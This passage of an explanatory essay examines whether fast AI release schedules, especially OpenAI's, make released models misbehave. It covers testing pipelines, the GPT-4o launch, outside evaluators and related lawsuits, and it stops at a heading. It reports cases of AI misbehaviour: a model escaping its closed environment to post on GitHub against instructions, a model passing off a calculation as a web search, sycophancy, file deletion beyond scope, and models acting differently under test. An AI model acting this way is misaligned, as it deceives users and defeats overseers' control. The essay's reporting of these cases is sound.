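# Fast release schedules for AI models and how the released models behave

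## How a model is released and what it means for it to behave as intended

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions in other software in response to what a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them through products like ChatGPT and Claude. New models and updates now come out weeks or months apart. A developer's release schedule is the set of planned dates on which models and updates go public. It also determines the testing window, the time between a testable version and its release, when staff and outside testers can look for faults and engineers can repair them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions press reports that OpenAI cut its safety reviews significantly after GPT-4. If they are right, some testing windows have shrunk. Developers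 and their critics disagree about whether shorter windows harm behavioural safety, the degree to which a released model acts as its developer says it should, across ordinary and difficult use.

### From training to the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one developer's process step by step, though the company has added stages since. Researchers first train a base model on a very large body of text. The base model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent manner and no particular kinds of request that it refuses. It acquires these, along with other habits, in post-training. OpenAI's researchers start post-training by training the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system rates the answers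 and adjusts the model to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight that researchers give each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

Post-training cannot halt a launch, and it reveals little about faults that no signal measures. In a minor example of such a fault at OpenAI, one reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" style happened to favour metaphors about mythical creatures. "Nerdy" answers made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other styles. A later model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when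 staff found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

Researchers often test many small adjustments separately and merge the promising ones into a single candidate for release, which they can drop if it does badly. Merging is still risky because changes that look good individually may do harm together. OpenAI suspects this happened with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew because the model flattered users too heavily.

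The candidate then goes through evaluations, which are repeatable tests that each score one ability or kind of behaviour. Some cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats those scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Others cover safety, and a model that fails these can be held back. In a May 2025 document, OpenAI said its launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Staff also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They tested for deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) as well, but mainly to track progress over time. In the same document, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.

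Evaluations find the faults their designers thought to look for. To find others, OpenAI now also replays old conversations, a method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's answer, and have the candidate model answer instead. They use the results to estimate how often a fault will occur in real use, and OpenAI has considered these results when making release decisions. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 500 faults in every 100 million messages.

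For its most advanced models, and for products that open new risks, OpenAI adds red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This tests how well the safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and sometimes uncovers a risk nobody had listed. A separate assessment covers severe risks, such as whether the model could materially help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts the scale of concern at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high.

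So people inside OpenAI have explicit power to stop a launch on these grounds. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders advise, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Among OpenAI's own staff, senior people in existing teams are responsible for the severe-risk work, with separate leads for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company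 denied this and said that the leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

Some faults appear only when a person spends time with the model. Experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to each candidate model at length before launch, in sessions they call "vibe checks", and look for what automated tests miss, such as a tone that feels wrong. Trial use by staff has since become a separate stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may call off a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work.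 The model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI monitors all of its activity. Staff review the alerts from this period before the public release. However, an AI company's employees are hardly representative of its customers, and their trial use probably reveals more about programming and office work than about the personal advice that many people seek from a chatbot.

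After that, OpenAI releases the model to the public gradually. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those of users on the old version. A poor result can stop the release. A good result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows what users like when they read an answer, and they may like answers that are bad for them.

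In a staged rollout, the developer then widens access step by step while staff watch usage data and complaints. Reviewers, helped by AI agents, also search past activity for misuse and for lapses by the model. If something is wrong, the quickest remedy is to change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. A rollback, which restores the earlier version, is slower; OpenAI needed around 24 hours for one in 2025. Neither remedy changes the conversations users have already had.

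### What "as intended" means

At each of these steps, staff need a standard to compare the model with. One such standard is a behaviour specification, a developer's published account of how its model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives examples of both. A hard rule prohibits helping a user build a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default, so the model should generally comply if a user asks it to mock him for fun.

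One of the defaults is that the model should assume good intentions and not judge the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant answer mentions heavy regulation and strong competition and then provides the plan, while an answer that first asks the user ethical questions breaches the default. The breach harms nobody, and many readers might prefer that answer. It counts as a fault only because the developer said beforehand that the model should not do this.

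"As intended" is therefore a different standard from "good", and it changes over time. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, so the company may already know about a gap on release day and be working to close it. Other gaps are accidental. Training can teach a habit that nobody wanted, and it can't cover every situation that a large public will produce. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in a new situation. If a model doesn't yet follow a newly written rule, that is weak evidence that its release was rushed. A regression, meaning a behaviour that was acceptable in the earlier version and is worse in the new one, is stronger evidence, because testers could compare it with the earlier version and could in principle have caught it.

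### Misuse, dangerous capability and misbehaviour

Public debate about AI safety tends to conflate problems that need different remedies. People may misuse a model, for example by asking it for instructions for a violent act. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes the harm a model does by following such instructions from the harm it does through its own errors of fact, reasoning or execution. The remedy for misuse is to refuse these requests and monitor the people who make them.

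A model may also be too capable to release safely, even if it behaves faultlessly in every test. The worry is what it would enable people to do if the safeguards failed. OpenAI and other developers test for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter precautions apply.

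A model can also misbehave with ordinary users who have asked for nothing improper. GPT-5.1 did this when it used its web browser as a calculator and presented the step as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Another example is sycophancy, the tendency to put flattering or agreeing with a user ahead of the truth or the user's interest. A coding assistant that deletes files it had no permission to touch also misbehaves, because it exceeds its authorised scope, the actions a user has permitted it to take during a task.

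These categories overlap. OpenAI's list of severe risks includes loss of control, in which a model evades its developer's or user's controls, and this involves both dangerous capability and misbehaviour. Misbehaviour with ordinary users bears most directly on behavioural safety, but formal checks covered it least. The launch-blocking tests that OpenAI described in 2025 were mainly for misuse, and its risk thresholds concern dangerous abilities, so a model could pass both and still be a bad companion or a careless assistant.

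### New models, updates and standing instructions

How much of this review a model gets depends on what the developer is changing. A new top model gets the most. It goes through the whole sequence and outside testing, and the developer writes a system card, a report on the model's tests and known faults.

An update to a live model involves new post-training under an existing name, and users may not notice the change. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run only what it calls "lighter-touch" evaluations of severe risk when it releases an updated model. The company decides every six months whether to revise its formal risk report on each of its most capable models, and it does not consider a revision necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exemption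 will often apply if releases are frequent enough.

Developers can change a model's behaviour considerably without any training by editing its standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. In April 2026 Anthropic's newest model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so engineers added an instruction that limited it to 25 words between actions and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more. They tested the change for several weeks, saw no regression on the evaluations they had chosen, and released it with the model on 16 April. Users were by then complaining about the assistant's quality for several reasons. While investigating, the engineers removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation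 showed that the new instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and they withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less intelligent, it has also promised a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release.

### Three views of the cause

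Some people blame short schedules when released models misbehave, because testers run out of time to find faults and engineers run out of time to repair them. Supporters of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing often and in small steps, argue that frequent releases make models safer because real use exposes faults that no test would. Others mainly blame the launch decision, because managers sometimes release a model despite warnings.

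These views differ on whether extra weeks of testing would find the faults that now reach the public, and on whether the known incidents were caused by haste or by something else, such as a badly chosen reward signal or a tester's ignored warnings. They also differ on whether a developer could delay a release longer without losing customers to a rival that didn't wait.

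## The view that short schedules make released models misbehave

Former employees, people who tested OpenAI's models and families now suing the company think it sets a launch date and then fits the testing into whatever time is left. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable future systems, resigned that May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024 quoted both men. The families' lawyers go further and argue that a rushed test in spring 2024 let a defective product reach people who later killed themselves.

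The testers and former staff worry mainly about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the evaluations they describe as rushed mostly test for dangerous abilities. The families worry about how a chatbot talks to a person in distress, which is a matter of behavioural safety. It is reasonable to extend the insiders' argument to behavioural safety, because a tight deadline leaves less time for every kind of test, but most of their testimony isn't directly about ordinary misbehaviour.

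### What a fixed date does to testing

If training takes longer than planned and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time, and developers are most likely to drop the slowest tests. A computer can put thousands of stored questions to a model overnight, but other tests need people or further training. OpenAI, for instance, committed to fine-tuning models to test whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. This means training a model further on specialised material to bring out abilities that a determined misuser might reach. It requires purpose-built datasets and outside experts, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Reviewing the test method also takes time. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening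 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a process of several weeks, after which the company changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments.

Repairs also take time, and extra staff can't do all the steps at once, because engineers have to find a fault before they retrain the model and retrain it before they test it again. If a round of tests takes two days and a round of retraining takes five, a nine-day window has room to test the model, retrain it and retest it, but not for a second attempt if the repair fails or breaks something else. With less time than that, staff can add a standing instruction, block some requests with a filter, or release the model with the fault in it.

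A deadline also affects which version of a model people test. Testers who wait for the finished model may run out of time, so they start on a checkpoint, a saved version from partway through training. Any post-training after that point can change the model's refusals and manner, which are what behavioural tests measure. Testing only the checkpoint would miss any fault introduced later.

Sometimes the repairs continue after the launch. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that this happened with o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Their source said that the post-training team was still refining o1 weeks later, although it normally finishes before a release. The source also said that many teams had thought the model wasn't ready, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had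 overruled them because he wanted to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had shown OpenAI's evaluations to be rigorous and that the company had delivered o1 safely.

A short schedule can also delay the system card, because the tests have to be written up in the same crowded weeks. A late card doesn't make a model misbehave, but it means outside researchers can't see what the developer skipped while many users are first trying the model.

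None of this is unique to AI, and there is evidence of a similar effect in drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline. Whether the effect matters for AI depends on how short developers' testing windows have become.

### The Financial Times account of April 2025

The most detailed claim supporting this view comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the finding that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The example at the time was o3, a reasoning model released later that month. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week with new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought that more capable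 models called for more caution.

One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. This is the most important detail in the account, because a one-week test would have missed them. But it is one person's recollection, and testers may find such abilities faster now than in 2022, because they can start with many of the methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent as they went along.

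The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI had done its promised fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. One source, a former technical employee, called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a different version.

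OpenAI defended the shorter tests, saying that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and said that it followed best practice and documented what it did. In the replies quoted by The Decoder and City AM, the company did not deny that testers had less time, so that claim is fairly secure even though its sources are anonymous.

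The complaint about checkpoints is weaker for o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). If OpenAI's answer is right, outsiders did see something very close to the released model, although a tester with only a few days could have done little with it.

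### Release intervals, system cards and outside access

Release dates and system cards give a second way to check the premise. Each interval in the table starts from the earlier model named in brackets, because developers often work on several lines of models at once.

| Model | Public release | Interval | Outside access before release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 15 weeks (GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT) | Six months | Same day |
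| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 27 weeks (GPT-4 Turbo) | About ten weeks, on successive versions | 12 weeks late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | 7 weeks (Gemini 2.0 Pro) | Unclear | 3 weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Under 7 weeks (GPT-4.5) | Unclear | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 19 weeks (o1) | Days, for some testers | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 16 weeks (o3) | Early checkpoints, for an unstated time | Same day |
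| GPT-5.6, August update | August 2026 | About a month (GPT-5.6) | Unclear | With the update |

The intervals between releases do not shrink steadily. GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, yet it had one of the longest testing windows of any model, because OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT was public. Closely spaced releases are therefore weak evidence of short tests. By the autumn of 2024, Lazzaro (2024), in *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI’s rapid progress*, counted several new models from different companies within a few days. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, but the two models came from separate lines, and testing of o3 was not limited to those two days.

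Testing time fell between GPT-4 and o3 for at least some testers. It is hard to establish how far it fell for others, or how far it has fallen since. OpenAI reports that outside assessors tested GPT-5 for deception and for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. It describes in some detail what they received, including early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some groups, the model's written reasoning, but it doesn't say how long any of them had access.

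Missing and late reports are easier to confirm. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. That is a fair reason if a system card is meant to document severe risks, since a less capable model adds few, but a poor one if the card should also tell people how a model behaves, because a weaker model can flatter or mislead a user just as well. Google said its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late because it had released the model only as an experiment, though members of the public were already using it.

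OpenAI's later record is better, and it suggests that a developer on a fast schedule can still publish reports on its models. OpenAI published o3's card with the model despite the complaints about the time for testing it. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July 2026 and another card for an update about a month later. In the second card, OpenAI explained that it had carried over the safeguards it built for GPT-5.6. It also included dedicated tests of behaviour with users under 18 for the first time. A developer can evidently document a model every month if it reuses most of the work. The tests for teenagers, however, came a year after the first of the lawsuits discussed below, which concerned a 16-year-old boy.

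### Outside testers' access in late 2026

Until recently, outside testers often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, thinks this is inadequate even if the testers have enough time, because some risks arise while a company is using a model internally, others depend on the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Outside testers have also worked under tight confidentiality. Under OpenAI's contracts, extracts of which it published in November 2025, assessors needed its written approval to publish and had to treat anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential.

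In September 2026 the leading developers promised something much more ambitious. They committed themselves to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The terms of the four embedded assessors that OpenAI named in November differ a good deal:

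- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so in internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR, which measures what AI agents can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
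- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task.

Transluce's work is the closest to behavioural safety. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes privileged access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, but states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It accepts no payment, can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete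 findings to the board committee that oversees safety. The published terms give it no power to delay a release.

Critics think OpenAI has retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit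 them, but agreed that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged.

The change of timing matters more to the argument about schedules than the dispute over internal messages does, because an assessor who studies training for four months does not depend on the last week before a launch. The improvement would be large if developers kept it up. So far it consists of pilots at one company, mostly for models in training and internal use, and the assessments that began this winter have not yet produced public results.

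### Whether calendar time is the right measure

Critics usually give too little attention to OpenAI's defence of shorter tests. A team that has automated its evaluations can do in a day what once took weeks. It can also write the questions, book the experts and rehearse the procedure before the model arrives, and the length of the testing window doesn't include that work. The time needed also depends heavily on how new the model is. GPT-4 was a large advance on anything the public had used, so its testers had to discover what it could do. An update to a familiar model raises fewer questions, and the developer can concentrate on what has changed. On this account, six months of testing in 2023 and a few days in 2025 are not directly comparable.

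People who hold this view reply that automation helps most with faults that somebody has already turned into a test. Finding unfamiliar faults takes people who try things, compare notes and follow up strange answers, and this kind of search reportedly took two months with GPT-4. After finding a fault, developers still have to retrain the model before they can retest it, however many computers they have. The argument that new releases are only small steps also fits poorly with o3, the model that prompted the Financial Times story, because OpenAI presented it as a considerable advance in mathematics, coding and science.

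Small changes can also have disproportionate effects, as Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers did. That case does not fully support either side, because exposing the problem required a wider range of evaluations rather than more time on the same tests.

Both sides would learn more from knowing which version people tested, which planned tests they dropped, and whether they had enough time to fix a fault and check the fix than from knowing how many days the schedule allowed. Developers seldom publish these details. More is known about the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, because journalists and an OpenAI employee have described it at some length.

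### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the testing procedure in its new Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through the procedure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained.

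A representative of the preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he considered a week sufficient to complete them. Even so, he said, his team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." He had foreseen the problem, and in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results.

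The preparations and the earlier testing make the week seem less reckless than it sounds. According to OpenAI's August system card, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June, so some began ten weeks before the launch and some continued after it. The week applied to the evaluations of severe risk. The fallback was also a safeguard, because managers could release it if they had to reject the newer version, but it protected users only against faults that a week of testing would reveal.

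Kahn and colleagues later reported a harsher version from their own sources, in which staff had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them the date could not change. At launch, they had not completed or verified all the tests, and relied on a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

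According to one source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium", but the researcher thought it might be "high", and the company had promised not to release a model with a high rating. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the original rating was correct. Outsiders cannot determine who was right. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The same finding would therefore not have the same consequence today.

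OpenAI has consistently denied that it compromised on safety. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. She also said that OpenAI had held back some features to continue the safety work. One of these was the new voice feature, which the company delayed for further tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

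The short test is well established because OpenAI's representative confirmed it. The reports of early party invitations come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI's published replies did not dispute them. The reason for the date is less certain. Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May, a day after OpenAI's broadcast, and sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had chosen the day to draw attention away from its rival. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

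### What the lawsuits add

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their son Adam. He was 16 and had confided in ChatGPT for months before he killed himself that April. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) contains the fullest legal statement of the view that rushed releases make models misbehave. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman brought the launch forward when he learned of Google's plans. They also allege that the company compressed months of planned evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025 aged 24, makes the same claims in her *Complaint* (2026). State attorneys general have since brought their own suits.

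A complaint presents one side's case before a court has tested it, and these two claim more than the press reports they draw on. The sources in those reports said the launch date was chosen to pre-empt Google, but not that Altman had abandoned an existing plan for a later launch. They also said that Murati, not Altman, refused the extra time for GPT-4o, although she may have been carrying out his decision.

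Some of the supporting evidence is about other events. Carrier's lawyers quote a tester who called the reduction in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but the tester was talking to the Financial Times about o3 in 2025. The Raines cite Saunders's remarks about rushed work as something he revealed after the launch. He had left OpenAI three months before the launch, so he cannot have seen the week in question, although his account does suggest that the problem was older than GPT-4o. Both complaints attribute the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, to the rushed launch. He had been absent from the company since the previous November, when he took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

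The Raines also argue that a rushed schedule could have caused the particular failure that harmed their son. OpenAI published its first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. They allege that haste left it with contradictory rules, which required the model to refuse requests concerning self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant. These instructions are in tension. But the Model Spec usually describes behaviour that the models do not yet fully show, so it is uncertain how much this text shaped the model released that week.

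The Raines' argument about test design is stronger because they identify a specific test that would have revealed a specific fault before release. GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, includes results for GPT-4o on conversations of several turns. The Raines infer from it that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. The model responded acceptably to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time on single questions, but only 73.5% of the time in the longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. However, the complaint does not show that anyone had a test of long conversations ready in May 2024 and dropped it to meet the release date. Staff may not have thought of it, and another month of testing with single questions would have produced the same score.

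The greatest difficulty for both suits is that OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. It updated the model in November 2024 and January 2025, and several more times between April and July 2025, including the sycophantic April update that it withdrew. It also revised the Model Spec in February 2025. The Raines treat that revision as a turning point, and allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Carrier's account is even harder to reconcile with the claim about the launch. She says that GPT-4o became her daughter's default model in May 2024 and that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately for the rest of that year, until updates changed it.

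By the plaintiffs' own chronology, the model that OpenAI tested so hurriedly behaved acceptably with Alice Carrier for more than seven months, and the worst conversations took place with versions that did not exist in May 2024. The original design may still have contributed, since OpenAI built the updates on it. But attributing these deaths to a short testing window would require knowing how long OpenAI tested the later updates and what its staff looked for.

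## The view that frequent release makes models safer

Supporters of iterative deployment accept that released models sometimes misbehave, but they doubt that longer testing would prevent it. Nobody can test everything that millions of people will ask of a chatbot, so they think developers should release in small steps, watch what happens and correct faults quickly. OpenAI has argued this at length, but it also earns money from early releases, so evidence from outside the industry is important. The most useful evidence comes from a web browser.

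### From GPT-2 to safety cases

In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared malicious uses. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced but says the episode led the company to iterative deployment, which he describes as "one of the most important things we've figured out".

The policy was explicit by 2023, when OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first, so that it would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". It expected to learn from "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and it hoped the public and lawmakers would have time to adapt. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the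 benefits.

OpenAI gave its reasons more fully in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had treated GPT-2 with exaggerated caution, which would make sense as practice if AGI were going to arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI allowed that a future model might be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed.

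Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history and objected that the document put the burden of proof in the wrong place. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that it biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The burden of proof is important when the schedule is short, because a test that nobody had time to run produces no evidence of danger.

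OpenAI has since qualified its position. In April 2026 Altman wrote that the company did not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, long before anyone outside the company uses the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then begun releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, though neither was stopping. The policy in 2026 therefore puts more weight on widening access in steps than it once did.

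### The case for small steps

Some faults depend on how people use a model, and that use changes. When OpenAI reviewed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, it noted that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Testers could have spent longer on the update and still missed this, because their idea of ordinary use was out of date.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a better-documented example. The company gave staff limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, while the task's public rules said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding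 a weakness in its closed environment and then posted the results on GitHub.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also found that the model was bad at remembering instructions over long tasks, and trained it to do better. It added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something the user would never have approved. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that when a model did better on the evaluations drawn from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

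This is good evidence that real work exposes faults that prepared tests miss. It is weaker evidence for frequent public release, because employees found the faults, and OpenAI could easily pause access when so few people had it. Critics of short schedules could cite the same episode to argue for a longer internal trial.

Small steps should also make a fault easier to trace, because an engineer who has changed only one thing has fewer possible causes to check when behaviour gets worse. Anthropic traced part of Claude Code's decline to a single sentence by removing instructions one at a time. But this benefit depends on the size of each change, and frequent releases aren't always small. OpenAI updated GPT-4o often, yet the April 2025 update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how they had interacted.

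Frequent releases also give a developer practice. In 2011, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched from releasing a major version about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) reports that, according to two Mozilla engineers, the repetition pushed them to automate the whole release process, including steps that had previously come up too rarely to be worth automating. An AI developer that rarely releases anything may not discover that its rollback procedure is broken until it needs to use it.

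The engineers' other point is relevant to the complaint about fixed dates. A team is tempted to push in unfinished work if missing a release means waiting a year for the next one, but less so if the wait is six weeks. One engineer recalled Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, as a time of crisis because it took so long to complete. On this argument, a deadline damages testing mainly when missing it causes a long delay, which frequent releases prevent. That is persuasive for a browser feature, but it applies to an AI model only if managers let a late model wait. According to Kahn and colleagues, Murati told the safety teams that the date for GPT-4o could not move.

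### How a developer corrects a released model

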